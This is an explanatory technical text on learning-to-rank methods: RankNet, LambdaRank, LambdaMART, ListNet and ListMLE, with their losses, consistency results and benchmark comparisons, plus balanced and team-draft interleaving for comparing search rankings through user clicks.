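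### Training one network on two pages

Backpropagation is the usual way to train a neural network. It works backward from the output to find how much a small change in each weight would change the output. RankNet needs this information for two pages at once. It runs the network on page i and stores the value and slope at every node, then runs the same network, with the same weights, on page j. The slope of the cost for a weight w is

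(P − P̄) · (∂s_i/∂w − ∂s_j/∂w).

For a linear function, the second factor is the difference between the two feature vectors, as in the support vector machine of Herbrich and colleagues. In an example like theirs, a page with features (3, 1) should rank above one with features (1, 2), and the weights are (1, 1). The score difference is 1, so P is 0.73 and the slope of the cost is −0.27 × (2, −1). A step of size 0.1 changes the weights to (1.05, 0.97) and the score difference to 1.13.

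The first version of RankNet updated the weights after every pair. Burges (2010), in *From RankNet to LambdaRank to LambdaMART*, describes a much faster method, which adds up the pushes on each page from all its pairs and then runs backpropagation once per page. Suppose three pages with grades 2, 1 and 0 have the same score. Every pair then has P = 0.5 and pushes its two pages apart with a force of 0.5. The best page gets a total push of 1 upward, the worst gets 1 downward, and the pushes on the middle page cancel. A hundred pages spread evenly over five grades form 4,000 pairs with different grades, so the pair-by-pair method needs 8,000 backward passes and the faster one needs 100. The change made training time grow almost linearly with the number of pages per query instead of almost quadratically. It also led to LambdaRank, RankNet's successor.

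### Which target probabilities fit together

Since each page has a single score, the targets for different pairs aren't independent. As in Good's derivation of the Bradley–Terry model, odds multiply along a chain, so targets of 0.6 for A over B and 0.6 for B over C force a target of 0.69 for A over C. Burges and colleagues write the rule in terms of probabilities as

P̄_AC = P̄_AB·P̄_BC / (1 + 2·P̄_AB·P̄_BC − P̄_AB − P̄_BC),

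which is 0.36/0.52 = 0.69 here. Confidence grows with the length of the chain, so five steps of 0.6 give 0.88, while a chain of ties stays at 0.5.

They also prove how many targets one can choose freely. Choosing a target for each neighboring pair in any ordering of the pages fixes the target for every other pair, because the score differences add up. For 50 pages, 49 targets determine all 1,225. Any 49 pairs that link all the pages together would also work, such as one reference page paired with each of the others.

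The theorem as stated allows targets of exactly 0 and 1, but it can fail for those values. If A certainly beats B and C certainly beats B, the probability that A beats C is undetermined, and the formula above gives 0/0. The theorem holds for targets strictly between 0 and 1.

Real judgments needn't satisfy the condition. Suppose judges prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 60% of the time but are evenly split between A and C. RankNet can still train on these targets, but its total loss is lowest when it predicts about 0.53 for A over B, 0.53 for B over C and 0.57 for A over C, none of which match the targets. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) relaxes the condition by letting each pair depart from the Bradley–Terry model by its own amount, measured in log odds. Here A and C would need a departure of −0.81, which lowers the log odds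 from 0.81 (a probability of 0.69) to zero (a probability of 0.5). Such a model fits the judgments better, but a search engine still needs one number per page to sort a list.

### Is the Bradley–Terry model too restrictive?

RankNet predicts the same probabilities as the Bradley–Terry model with strengths e^(s_i). Burges and colleagues nevertheless call that model's assumption of underlying strengths "overly restrictive" for their purposes. Their example is a ranking in which A is certain to beat both B and C, and B is certain to beat C. No strengths can produce these probabilities, because B would need a strength of zero to be certain to lose to A and a positive strength to be certain to beat C.

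The objection also applies to RankNet. The logistic function is below 1 for every finite score difference, so no finite scores can produce the example. Scores of 20, 10 and 0 give A over B, and B over C, a probability of 0.99995, and so do strengths of e^20, e^10 and 1. Any finite scores can be converted to positive strengths and back, so the two models can express the same probabilities. Certainty would require infinite score differences, and a single real number per page can't place A infinitely far above B and B infinitely far above C.

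Statisticians treat certainty as a problem of estimation. According to Butler and Whelan, Lester Ford showed in 1957 that the estimated strengths are not all finite if the items can be split into two groups, one of which won every comparison with the other. Butler and Whelan's procedure finds the pairs that cause this, gives them a probability of 0 or 1, and estimates the rest as usual.

Targets taken from relevance grades always violate Ford's condition, because the pages with the highest grade for a query beat all the others. If every page had its own free score, the cost would keep falling as the scores moved apart, without reaching a minimum. RankNet's pages share the network's weights, which usually prevents this, because a change that separates one pair may misorder another. Burges and colleagues also measured NDCG on separate queries after each of up to 100 passes through the training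 data and kept the best network, which came after 20 passes for the linear version and 22 for the two-layer one.

### Results on artificial and real data

Burges and colleagues first tested RankNet on artificial pages, each with 50 random numbers as features. They scored the pages with a known function and divided the scores into six grades. When the known function was a small random neural network, a two-layer RankNet trained on 12,500 pages put 97.7% of the test pairs in the right order, compared with 90.1% for a linear one. With only 100 training pages, both reached about 82%. When the known function was a random polynomial, both reached only 69%, even with 12,500 pages.

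They used the polynomial data to test whether training on ties helps. With 5,000 pages, adding the tied pairs raised the number of training pairs from 101,858 to 122,500, but the share of correctly ordered test pairs barely changed, at 68.8% with ties and 69.0% without. (The paper calls these figures errors, but they rise with more data and match its accuracies for the same task.) They rightly limited the conclusion to this kind of data. Two artificial pages have the same grade because their true scores are close, while a judge may give "poor" to pages that have little else in common. Burges's 2010 account of RankNet uses only pairs with different labels for training.

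The main test used 17,004 queries from a commercial search engine's American market, each with up to 1,000 pages returned by a simpler ranker. The 569 features came from the page's text, title and address, from the text of links to it, and from properties of the page that don't depend on the query. Many features were counts, which Burges and colleagues replaced with their logarithms so that the network could learn products of them more easily. Judges had rated one or more pages per query from 1 (poor match) to 5 (excellent match).

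The ratings were flawed as training data because judges had originally rated top-ranked pages to compare rankings, so a "poor" page was sometimes quite relevant. To supply clearly bad pages, Burges and colleagues added a random 2% of the unrated pages with a grade of 0. Judging by the size of the test set, the added pages made up about half of the training pages. The 11,336 training queries had 384,314 pages and 3,464,289 pairs, about 300 pairs per query.

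They compared RankNet with RankProp and three versions of PRank. RankProp trains a network on single pages by repeatedly fitting numerical targets and adjusting them to reflect the network's current ranking. The table gives the mean NDCG over the top 15 results for 2,834 test queries and the time for 100 passes through the training data.

| Method | NDCG at 15 | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| PRank with products of feature pairs | 0.327 | 39 h 52 min |
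| Linear PRank | 0.412 | 11 min |
| Average of many PRank models | 0.454 | 10 h 23 min |
| RankProp, one layer | 0.460 | 23 min |
| RankNet, linear | 0.477 | 1 h 7 min |
| RankNet, two layers | 0.488 | 5 h 51 min |

The 95% confidence interval is about ±0.01 for each score. Linear RankNet and linear PRank are both linear functions of the same features, so the 0.065 gap between them must come from the training method. Linear RankNet leads RankProp by only 0.017, and their confidence intervals overlap slightly. The second layer added 0.011, which isn't statistically significant at the 5% level. The linear network scored 0.479 on the training queries, almost the same as on the test queries, so more data wouldn't have helped it much. The two-layer network scored 0.500 on the training queries and might still have gained from more data.

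None of the competing methods trained on pairs. Burges and colleagues put off a comparison with RankBoost for lack of space and didn't include the Ranking SVM. The results are therefore good evidence that training on pairs works better than PRank's thresholds, but they can't show whether the logistic loss is better than the hinge or exponential loss.

Only about 1% of the test pages had ratings, and unrated pages counted as worthless. If an excellent but unrated page came first and the only rated page came second, NDCG would fall from 1 to 0.63. Some relevant pages were surely unrated, which probably explains part of the low scores. NDCG isn't a percentage of correct answers, though Linden's blog post *MSN Search and Learning to Rank* (June 2005) read the scores as an accuracy of under 50%, which seemed mediocre to him. With so few ratings, even the differences between methods may be distorted,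 since a method gets no credit for finding good pages that are unrated.

### The cost of a wrong label

Judges make mistakes, and Burges and colleagues described their own training data as very noisy. If a judge wrongly labels B as better than A when the scoring function correctly scores A higher, the label pulls the scores in the wrong direction. The table gives the strength of this pull, which is the slope of the loss, for three sizes of A's lead.

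| A's lead over B | Hinge | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 1 | 20.1 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 1 | 148.4 | 0.99 |

The gradient of a pair's loss with respect to its score difference can grow without limit under the exponential loss but never exceeds 1 in size under the logistic and hinge losses, so those two are about equally robust to a few badly wrong labels.

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) confirms the similarity in an experiment with pairs of handwritten digits, in which a model learned from noisy preferences to score larger digits higher. With no added noise, the logistic loss gave a test accuracy of 89.8% and the hinge loss 89.4%. With 20% of the labels reversed at random, the accuracies were 73.9% and 74.5%, and with 40% reversed, they were 58.3% and 57.6%. The experiment didn't include the exponential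 loss. Symmetric losses performed better at the two highest noise levels. A loss is symmetric if its values at s and −s add up to the same constant for every s, so reversing a fixed share of the labels at random only rescales the expected loss and adds a constant.

Gao and Zhou (2012), in *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization*, identified a separate problem with the hinge loss when labels are uncertain. They asked whether minimizing a pairwise loss for ranking good items above bad ones also gives the best possible AUC when data are unlimited and the scoring function can take any form. It does for the logistic and exponential losses but not always for the hinge loss. When labels are uncertain, the hinge loss for any single pair is smallest at a score difference of exactly 1. Three items can't all be 1 apart, because if A is 1 above B and B is 1 above C, then A is 2 above C.

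For example, suppose three equally common types of page are relevant 60%, 45% and 40% of the time. The logistic loss is smallest when the scores are the log odds of relevance, 0.41, −0.20 and −0.41, which rank the types correctly. The hinge loss is smallest at 1, 0 and 0, so it leaves the second and third types tied. Squaring the hinge loss removes the tie. However, Gao and Zhou also cite 2010 work by Duchi and colleagues in which all three losses fail in a broader ranking setting with queries and graphs of preferences.

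Other researchers criticized RankNet's loss. *Learning a document ranking function using fidelity-based error measurements*, a patent document, lists two disadvantages, and *FRank* proposes the fidelity loss as a remedy. The first disadvantage is that the cross-entropy can't reach zero unless the target is 0 or 1. With a target of 0.8, for instance, it never falls below 0.50. This is harmless for training, because the minimum is still at the right score difference and subtracting a constant from the loss doesn't change its slope. The second is that the loss has no upper limit, so a few pairs that are hard to order can dominate the total. The fidelity loss is bounded, but a loss that is bounded over all score differences can't be convex unless it is constant, so even a linear scoring function could get stuck in a false minimum.

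Soft targets give RankNet milder protection against wrong labels. If 10% of the labels are expected to be wrong, the target can be set to 0.9 instead of 1, and training then stops widening the gap at a score difference of 2.2. *DrEM* (2026), on video recommendation, instead estimates the chance that each preference is reversed and corrects the pairwise loss accordingly. In its analysis, the correction helps more when the estimate is closer to the true chance.

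### RankNet in Microsoft's search engine

The 2005 paper doesn't name the search engine that supplied its data. In the MSN Search blog post *Local, Relevance, and Japan!* (June 21, 2005), the general manager, Ken Moss, wrote that the engine had received a new ranker the day before, a neural net "which we internally call 'RankNet'", developed with Burges and others at Microsoft Research. It replaced the ranker the engine had launched with in February. Moss reported better relevance, with particularly large gains in Japan, but gave only example queries and no measurements. Linden was surprised, because he had never heard of another search engine that ranked web results with a neural network on this scale.

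Microsoft's later accounts agree that RankNet trained much faster than The Flying Dutchman but differ on how long it took. The Microsoft Research retrospective gives a couple of hours on one machine, Burges gives about an hour in *Machine Learning for Industry*, and a Microsoft Research article about an award for the 2005 paper mentions one day on one PC. The paper's own times, from one to six hours, fall within this range.

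In the retrospective, Burges also credits RankNet's better relevance to the network's ability to learn nonlinear functions, which the older system couldn't learn. The published experiment supports this only weakly, since the two-layer network was barely ahead of the linear one. Speed may have mattered more. Burges writes that RankNet's main contribution was allowing faster experiments with more data, and that a fast method can soon overtake a slower one that starts out more accurate.

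RankNet was the first of three generations of rankers that Microsoft used in its search engine. It gives the same weight to placing a good page above a slightly worse one as to placing a perfect page above a terrible one, and no extra weight to the top of the list. Its successors addressed this, and by the time of the retrospective, Microsoft's engine, now called Bing, ranked pages with boosted decision trees.

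## From pairs to whole lists, 2006–2010

RankNet's loss penalizes a mistake at the bottom of a list as heavily as one at the top. Suppose five pages have the grades 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and one ranking swaps the top two while another swaps the bottom two. Each ranking has one misordered pair, but NDCG is 0.86 for the first and 0.998 for the second.

Reducing the number of misordered pairs can lower NDCG. Burges gives the example of a query with two relevant pages, at ranks 1 and 15, and 13 irrelevant pages between them. This list has 13 misordered pairs. Moving the relevant pages to ranks 4 and 10 leaves 11, so a pairwise loss may favor the change, but NDCG falls from 0.77 to 0.44.

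Long lists also dominate the training. If half of a query's pages are relevant, 10 pages form 25 pairs and 100 pages form 2,500, so the longer list has a hundred times the influence on the total loss. Averaging NDCG over queries gives both lists equal weight. Dividing each query's loss by its number of pairs would fix this, but Cao, Qin and colleagues (2007) objected to pairs on broader grounds in *Learning to Rank*. They argued that ranking is a prediction about a list, so whole lists should be the training examples.

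### Three families of methods

In the survey *Learning to Rank for Information Retrieval*, Liu (2009) divides the methods into pointwise, pairwise and listwise. The table gives a typical loss of each kind for one query, where s_j is the score of page j and l_j is its grade.

| Family | Typical loss | What the labels must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | Σ_j (s_j − l_j)² | A number for each page, on one scale for all queries |
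| Pairwise | Σ log(1 + e^(−(s_i − s_j))), over pairs with l_i > l_j | Which of two pages is better |
| Listwise | −Σ_j T_j log P_j, where P_j = e^(s_j)/Σ_k e^(s_k) | Labels for the whole list and a rule that turns them into target shares T_j, which add up to 1 |

Other losses fit the same forms. According to the *Yahoo! Learning to Rank Challenge Overview*, GBRank, a 2008 method, uses a squared hinge loss on pairs.

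The boundary between pairwise and listwise methods is loose. LambdaRank computes its training signal from pairs, but many writers call it listwise because the weight of each pair depends on the whole list. *Listwise Approach to Learning to Rank* (Xia, Liu and colleagues, 2008) classifies AdaRank, a boosting method, as listwise in the broad sense, while *An Alternative Cross Entropy Loss for Learning-to-Rank* (Bruch, 2019) classifies it as pairwise.

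### LambdaRank

LambdaRank grew out of the faster way to train RankNet, which adds up the pushes on each page before it adjusts the network. If page i has a higher grade than page j, RankNet pushes i up and j down with a force of

λ_ij = 1/(1 + e^(s_i − s_j)).

The total push on page i, written λ_i, is the sum of λ_ij over all pages j with lower grades, minus the sum of λ_ki over all pages k with higher grades. *Learning to Rank with Nonsmooth Cost Functions* (Burges, Ragno and Le, 2006) reported that, on 1,000 web queries, the new method trained a linear network 5.1 times faster and a two-layer network 8.0 times faster. On artificial data, doubling the number of pages per query multiplied the training time by about 3.8 with the old method and 2.3 with the new one.

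Training the network requires only the summed pushes from the loss, so Burges and his coauthors saw that they could choose the pushes directly, without first writing down a loss. NDCG has no useful slope, but once the program has sorted the pages by their current scores, it is easy to say which pages to push and how hard. For example, if one relevant page is at rank 2 and another is at rank 1,000, it makes sense to push the page at rank 2 harder, because a small change in its score would bring it to the top.

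LambdaRank multiplies RankNet's push by the change in NDCG that would result from swapping the two pages and leaving all others in place. To find that change, write G = 2^l − 1 for a page's gain and D = log(1 + r) for the divisor at its rank r. Before the swap, the two pages contribute G_i/D_i + G_j/D_j to the total, and afterward they contribute G_i/D_j + G_j/D_i. The difference is (G_i − G_j)(1/D_i − 1/D_j), so

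λ_ij = 1/(1 + e^(s_i − s_j)) · |ΔNDCG_ij|, with

|ΔNDCG_ij| = (2^(l_i) − 2^(l_j)) · |1/log(1 + r_i) − 1/log(1 + r_j)| / M,

where M is the total for the best possible order. In the example with five pages, the swap changes NDCG by 0.138 at the top and 0.002 at the bottom, so LambdaRank gives the top pair 67 times the weight.

In the example with 13 irrelevant pages, suppose that all the scores are nearly equal. RankNet then gives each relevant page a total upward push of about 6.5, or 0.5 from each of its 13 pairs. LambdaRank gives the page at rank 1 a push of 2.57 and the page at rank 15 a push of 0.42, so it mainly keeps the top page in place. If the scores are further apart, RankNet pushes the lower page harder than the top one, because all of the lower page's pairs are misordered.

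Burges and his coauthors did not derive this formula from a theory of NDCG. They tried ten rules, some of which treated the pages like weights joined by springs, and kept the one that worked best on validation data from web search. They then compared LambdaRank with RankNet on three datasets:

- On artificial data with 10,000 training queries, LambdaRank was clearly better.
- On web search data of the same size, a linear LambdaRank network did about as well as a two-layer RankNet when NDCG covered more of the list.
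- On search data from an internal company network, with only 400 queries, LambdaRank had the higher average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Does LambdaRank have a loss?

LambdaRank's pushes on page scores are the gradient of some loss only if a small change in page k's score affects the push on page j exactly as the same change in page j's score affects the push on page k. This condition holds while the order of the pages is fixed, and the loss is then RankNet's loss with each pair's term multiplied by its |ΔNDCG|. When two pages change places, however, the weights of their pairs jump, and Burges writes that the general loss depends on the model in a complicated way. Bruch reports that a later attempt to state the loss produced a function that isn't differentiable.

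Because LambdaRank had no known loss, researchers tested by experiment whether its training ends at a maximum of NDCG. Yue and Burges (2007) studied this question in *On Using Simultaneous Perturbation Stochastic Approximation for IR Measures*, and Burges later described the test. It changes a trained model's weights slightly in a random direction and measures the average NDCG on a large set of training queries. If NDCG falls in all of 459 random directions, one can be 99% confident that fewer than 1% of directions would raise it. Burges concludes that LambdaRank optimizes NDCG, and that replacing NDCG in the formula with another ranking measure optimizes that measure instead. The test can show only a local maximum, so a very different set of weights might still do better.

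### LambdaMART

LambdaMART applies the same pushes to boosted decision trees. Its boosting method, MART, builds a scoring function as a sum of regression trees. A regression tree sorts pages into groups, called leaves, using yes-or-no questions about their features, such as whether the title contains more than two query words. It gives every page in a leaf the same value. Each new tree approximates the λ's, which give the direction in which the scores should move.

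In each round, LambdaMART does the following:

1. It sorts each query's pages by their current scores and computes λ_i for every page. It also computes w_i, the sum of |ΔNDCG_ij| · ρ_ij(1 − ρ_ij) over the page's pairs, where ρ_ij is RankNet's push without the NDCG factor. This measures how quickly the push weakens as the score changes.
2. It fits a tree with a fixed number of leaves to the λ's by least squares, using the pages of all queries together.
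3. It gives each leaf the value Σλ_i / Σw_i, summed over the pages in that leaf. This is one step of Newton's method, which uses the curvature of a function to choose the size of the step.
4. It multiplies the tree by a learning rate, such as 0.1, and adds it to the scoring function.

Suppose pages with grades 1, 2 and 0 appear in that order and all have a score of 0. Their λ's are −0.033, 0.156 and −0.123, and their w's are 0.085, 0.078 and 0.061. The two-leaf tree that best fits these λ's separates the page with grade 2 from the other two. That page's leaf gets the value 0.156/0.078 = 2.0, and the other leaf gets −0.156/0.147 = −1.06. With a learning rate of 0.1, the scores become −0.106, 0.2 and −0.106. The best page is now first, and the next tree can separate the other two, which are still tied.

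LambdaRank adjusts all its weights after each query, while LambdaMART chooses each split in a tree using every page that reaches it. LambdaMART can therefore choose a split that makes the ranking worse for some queries if it improves the rankings overall. It can also start from the scores of an existing model, which helps adapt a ranker to a new market.

An ensemble of LambdaMART rankers won one track of a public Yahoo contest in 2010. The default ranking objective in XGBoost 3.0.0 is still based on LambdaMART.

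### ListNet and the Plackett–Luce model

ListNet, the method of Cao and colleagues, uses a probability model for whole orders, named after Plackett, who published it in 1975, and Luce. The Plackett–Luce model fills a list from the top. It chooses the first item with a probability proportional to its strength, removes it, and chooses the next in the same way from those that remain. If A, B and C have strengths 3, 2 and 1, the probability of the order A, B, C is 3/6 × 2/3 = 1/3. The probability that A comes before B, wherever C is, is 3/5, the same as in the Bradley–Terry model. In terms of scores, with strengths e^(s_i), the probability of an order y is

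P(y) = Π_i e^(s_y(i)) / Σ_{k≥i} e^(s_y(k)),

where y(i) is the item at rank i.

ListNet uses this model to turn the labels into one probability distribution over orders and the network's scores into another, then trains the network to reduce the cross-entropy between them. Ten pages have 3,628,800 possible orders, so this is impractical for all but the shortest lists. *Stochastic Top-k ListNet* (2015) explains that ListNet groups the orders by their first k items, which leaves n!/(n − k)! probabilities for n pages. With k = 1, ten pages need only ten probabilities, one for each page's chance of coming first. The softmax function, P_j = e^(s_j)/Σ_k e^(s_k), gives these probabilities, and the loss is the listwise one in the table above.

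With two pages and a target of 1 for the better one, the softmax loss is

−log(e^(s_1)/(e^(s_1) + e^(s_2))) = log(1 + e^(−(s_1 − s_2))),

which is the logistic pairwise loss. If the targets are T and 1 − T, it is RankNet's cross-entropy with a target probability of T. The pairwise loss is therefore a listwise loss on lists of two.

Cao and colleagues set the targets to T_j = e^(l_j)/Σ_k e^(l_k), where l_j is the grade of page j, so two pages with grades 1 and 0 have targets of 0.73 and 0.27. The loss for this pair is smallest when the better page scores 1 higher, and it rises if the gap widens. Xia and colleagues criticized ListNet's loss because it can therefore penalize a correct and confident ranking more than a wrong one.

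Their own method, ListMLE, takes one correct order for each query and maximizes its Plackett–Luce probability. Its loss keeps falling as correctly ordered scores move apart, and computing it takes time proportional only to the length of the list. Researchers later used the same likelihood to train on rankings of several language-model responses. But ListMLE needs a complete order, which graded labels don't supply, since a hundred pages with five grades have many ties. *Listwise Learning to Rank by Exploring Unique Ratings* (2020) points out that asking a model to choose one page from a set with the same rating can confuse it.

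### When pairwise losses lead to the wrong order

A loss is consistent if, with unlimited data and no restriction on the scoring function, minimizing it also gives the best possible ranking. In *On the Consistency of Ranking Algorithms* (2010), Duchi, Mackey and Jordan examined consistency when the goal is to misorder as few preferences as possible, with each preference weighted by its importance. Finding the best order is NP-hard, as it was for Cohen and colleagues, so no convex loss that can be minimized quickly is consistent for every set of preferences unless P = NP.

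Pairwise losses can fail even when the preferences fit together well. Duchi and colleagues call a problem low-noise if, whenever A is preferred to B and B to C, the net preference for A over C is at least the sum of the net preferences for A over B and B over C. They proved that no loss that sums a convex function of the score differences is consistent for all low-noise problems. This rules out the hinge, exponential and logistic losses, and requiring a larger margin for more important preferences doesn't help.

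An example with the logistic loss shows why. Suppose a large set of judgments has these proportions:

| Pair | Judgments for the first | Judgments for the second |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 30 | 0 |
| A and C | 80 | 40 |
| B and C | 5 | 0 |

The net preferences are 30 for A over B, 5 for B over C and 40 for A over C, so the problem is low-noise. The best order is A, B, C, which contradicts only 40 judgments. But the logistic loss is smallest when B scores 1.94 below A and C scores 0.84 below A, which puts C above B and contradicts 45. The conflicting judgments of A and C keep those two scores close together. Nobody prefers B to A, so the 30 judgments for A over B push B far below A, and the 5 judgments for B over C are too few to keep B above C.

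The failure depends on preferences that the Bradley–Terry model can't describe. If the judgments followed the model exactly, the logistic loss would recover the true scores and put every pair in the order that most judges prefer. Gao and Zhou's result that the logistic loss is consistent for AUC is compatible with this failure because it covers only items that are either good or bad, not arbitrary preferences between pairs.

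Duchi and colleagues proposed a loss that is consistent in low-noise problems. It sums a_ij(s_j − s_i), where a_ij is the weight of the preference for i over j, and adds a penalty that keeps the scores from growing without limit. With a squared penalty, the best score for each item is proportional to the total preference for it minus the total preference against it. In the example, these differences are 70 for A, −25 for B and −45 for C, which gives the right order. They are the potentials that Cohen and colleagues used at the start of their greedy algorithm.

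On a set of 100,000 film ratings, the new loss had a test error of 0.461 to 0.465, compared with 0.474 to 0.480 for the hinge and logistic losses. Its error was lower in all but one of the runs, though only by about 3%. The test also favored the new loss, because Duchi and colleagues weighted each pair by the difference between its two ratings, which guarantees low noise.

Xia and colleagues proved that the losses of ListNet and ListMLE are consistent for a different goal, in which a ranking is wrong unless the whole order is exactly right, so a swap at the bottom is as bad as a complete reversal. They assumed that the items have a true order, and that any list with two items in that order is more probable than the same list with the two exchanged. Neither this assumption nor low noise implies the other. In *The asymptotics of ranking algorithms* (2012), Duchi, Mackey and Jordan later proposed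 combining many people's partial preferences before fitting a ranking, because the procedures with guarantees needed a complete ranking from each person.

### Softmax cross-entropy and NDCG

None of these consistency results concerns NDCG. Bruch, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *An Analysis of the Softmax Cross Entropy Loss for Learning-to-Rank*, proved a link between NDCG and ListNet's loss for queries whose pages are either relevant or irrelevant, with the target divided equally among the relevant pages. The proof starts with the rank of a relevant page r, which is 1 plus the number of pages with higher scores. For each of those pages, e^(s_i − s_r) is more than 1, and for every other page it is positive, so

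rank of r ≤ Σ_i e^(s_i − s_r) = 1/P_r.

A page with a softmax probability of 0.5, for example, must rank first or second. The divisor log₂(1 + rank) is at most the rank, and the best possible total is at most the number of relevant pages, so a query's NDCG is at least the average P_r of its relevant pages. Taking logarithms and averaging over queries shows that the mean NDCG is at least e^(−L), where L is the average loss.

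If each query has one relevant page, a loss of 0.1 guarantees an NDCG of at least 0.90. The guarantee is much weaker for queries with several relevant pages, because their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. With ten relevant pages per query, the loss can't fall below log 10, so the bound never guarantees an NDCG above 0.1, even for a perfect ranking.

The bound doesn't hold for graded labels, and Bruch and colleagues tested whether ListNet does better relative to LambdaMART when the labels are binary. They trained both with the same kind of boosted trees on two public datasets with grades from 0 to 4, then again after changing every grade above 0 to 1. The table gives NDCG over the top five results, multiplied by 100.

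| Dataset | Labels | ListNet | LambdaMART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web30K | Five grades | 46.72 | 49.20 |
| Web30K | Two grades | 75.83 | 78.16 |
| Yahoo | Five grades | 72.90 | 74.16 |
| Yahoo | Two grades | 89.95 | 90.56 |

LambdaMART won every comparison. Its relative lead shrank with two grades, from 5.3% to 3.1% on Web30K and from 1.7% to 0.7% on Yahoo. Bruch and colleagues took this as support for their analysis, but it is weak support because all the scores are higher with two grades, which leaves less room for a lead. As a share of the gap between ListNet's score and a perfect 100, LambdaMART's lead grew on both datasets, from about 5% to 10% on Web30K and from 5% to 6% on Yahoo.

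Bruch extended the bound to graded labels by replacing e^(l_j) in ListNet's targets with 2^(l_j) − γ_j, where γ_j is any number between 0 and 1. This makes the targets resemble NDCG's gains. The resulting loss is convex and bounds a shifted logarithm of the mean NDCG. It is consistent with NDCG if each query has one fixed set of grades, or if each query receives a single click. In 100 random splits of the same two datasets, the new loss scored 48.23 on Web30K, against 48.08 for LambdaMART and 47.68 for ListNet. On Yahoo, the scores were 73.37, 73.00 and 71.76. All the differences are statistically significant, but the gain over LambdaMART is less than half a point. The advantage grew when Bruch replaced some of the training grades with random ones or added random irrelevant pages to each list.

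## Interleaving: comparing two rankings through users' clicks, 2008–2012

The tests of ListNet and LambdaMART measured NDCG, which depends on grades from human assessors. A search engine with enough users can also compare two rankings through clicks. Interleaving merges the two rankings into one list, shows it to ordinary users and counts how many of the results they click came from each ranking. Joachims used it in 2002 to compare his learned function with Google. Between 2008 and 2012, he and others examined how reliable it is.

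The main alternative to interleaving is an A/B test, which shows the old ranking to one random group of users and the new ranking to another, then compares the groups on a measure such as clicks per search. Interleaving instead shows every user results from both rankings.

### Balanced interleaving

Putting one ranking's results above the other's in the merged list would let position bias distort the comparison. Joachims therefore required that, for every n, the first n merged results consist of the top k_a results of one ranking and the top k_b of the other, with k_a and k_b differing by at most 1. All the results look alike, so users can't tell which ranking a result came from.

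This method later became known as balanced interleaving. It builds the list as follows:

1. A coin flip decides which ranking goes first.
2. The program takes the next result from the ranking it has followed less far down. If it has followed both equally far, it uses the one that goes first.
3. If that result is already in the merged list, the program skips it, but the skipped result still counts as a step down that ranking.
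4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the list is long enough.

Suppose the old ranking of four pages is W, X, Y, Z and the new one is X, Y, Z, W. If the old ranking goes first, the program adds W from the old ranking and X from the new one. It skips the old ranking's next page, X, because X is already in the merged list, and adds Y from the new ranking. It then skips the old ranking's Y for the same reason and adds Z from the new one. The merged list is W, X, Y, Z. If the new ranking goes first, the merged list is X, W, Y, Z.

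To count the clicks, the program finds the lowest result the user clicked and looks up its rank in each original ranking. The smaller of the two ranks is k, and the ranking with more clicked pages in its own top k wins the search. Joachims's list for "support vector machine", with clicks on results 1, 3 and 7, merged two rankings, A and B. Result 7 was fourth in A and missing from B's first eight, so k was 4. A won this search because its top four included all three clicked pages, while B's top four included only one, which both rankings had put first.

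If users have no preference, each ranking should win about half of the searches that have a winner. A sign test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as the observed one. Joachims's function beat Google by 29 wins to 13, for which this probability is about 2%.

### How random clicks can favor one ranking

Balanced interleaving has a flaw, as the example of the four pages W, X, Y and Z shows. If a user clicks one result without looking at its content, the winner depends only on the page clicked, not on which ranking went first.

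| Page clicked | Rank in old ranking | Rank in new ranking | k | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1 | 4 | 1 | Old |
| X | 2 | 1 | 1 | New |
| Y | 3 | 2 | 2 | New |
| Z | 4 | 3 | 3 | New |

If the user is equally likely to click any of the four pages, the new ranking wins 75% of the time, although the clicks contain no information about quality. It has an advantage because moving one page to the bottom raised the other three by one place. The bias is smaller if the user clicks high results more often, but with click probabilities proportional to 1/rank in the merged list, the new ranking still wins 64% of the time.

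The flaw matters only when the two rankings are related in this lopsided way, which can happen when a new ranking function is a small change to an old one. More data can't correct it, because extra clicks only make the false result more statistically significant.

### Team-draft interleaving

In 2008, Radlinski, Kurup and Joachims introduced team-draft interleaving, which merges two rankings much as two captains pick teams for a friendly match. In each round, a new coin flip decides which ranking goes first. The program adds that ranking's highest page not yet in the merged list, then the other ranking's highest remaining page. A click on a page counts only for the ranking it was added from.

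With the same two rankings, the first round always puts W on the old team and X on the new team, in random order. In the second round, both rankings have Y as their highest remaining page, so whichever goes first gets Y and the other gets Z. The four outcomes are equally likely:

| First in round 1 | First in round 2 | Merged list | Old team | New team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | W, X, Y, Z | W, Y | X, Z |
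| Old | New | W, X, Y, Z | W, Z | X, Y |
| New | Old | X, W, Y, Z | W, Y | X, Z |
| New | New | X, W, Y, Z | W, Z | X, Y |

At every rank, the page belongs to the old team in two of the four outcomes and to the new team in the other two. A user who ignores the pages' content therefore favors neither team, however strongly they prefer high positions. This holds for lists of any length, because each round adds two adjacent pages in random order.

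But team draft can miss a real difference. If Y is the only relevant page, the new ranking is better because it puts Y second instead of third. Team draft assigns Y to each team half the time, however, so the expected result is a tie. Balanced interleaving would give every click on Y to the new ranking. Team draft also adds some noise when both rankings put the same page first, because a coin flip decides which team gets its clicks. Balanced interleaving counts such a page for both rankings, so its clicks cancel.

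Amazon's search engineers have gone back to the balanced method and corrected its bias statistically, as *Debiased balanced interleaving at Amazon Search* describes.

### A test on arXiv.org

To test whether click measures can be trusted, researchers need rankings whose order of quality they already know. Radlinski, Kurup and Joachims made such rankings by degrading the results of a working search engine for the scientific papers on arXiv.org. A measure passes the test if it rates the original ranking above the degraded ones.

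They first tried eight absolute measures, which assign a number to a single ranking. These included the number of clicks, how often users reworded their queries, and how often they left a results page without clicking. None reliably reflected ranking quality at the study's sample sizes.

One reason is that a rise or fall in such measures can mean either better or worse results. Good results may attract more clicks because more of them look useful, or fewer because the first one answers the question. Someone who leaves without clicking may have given up or may have found the answer in a summary. Absolute measures also drift over time. Their values for the original ranking function differed somewhat between two months, although the function had not changed. Such drift makes a small loss of quality hard to detect.

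The paired tests did much better. Balanced and team-draft interleaving both identified the better of two rankings accurately and consistently. The researchers had adapted paired tests from sensory analysis, the field whose taste tests had led Bradley to paired comparisons.

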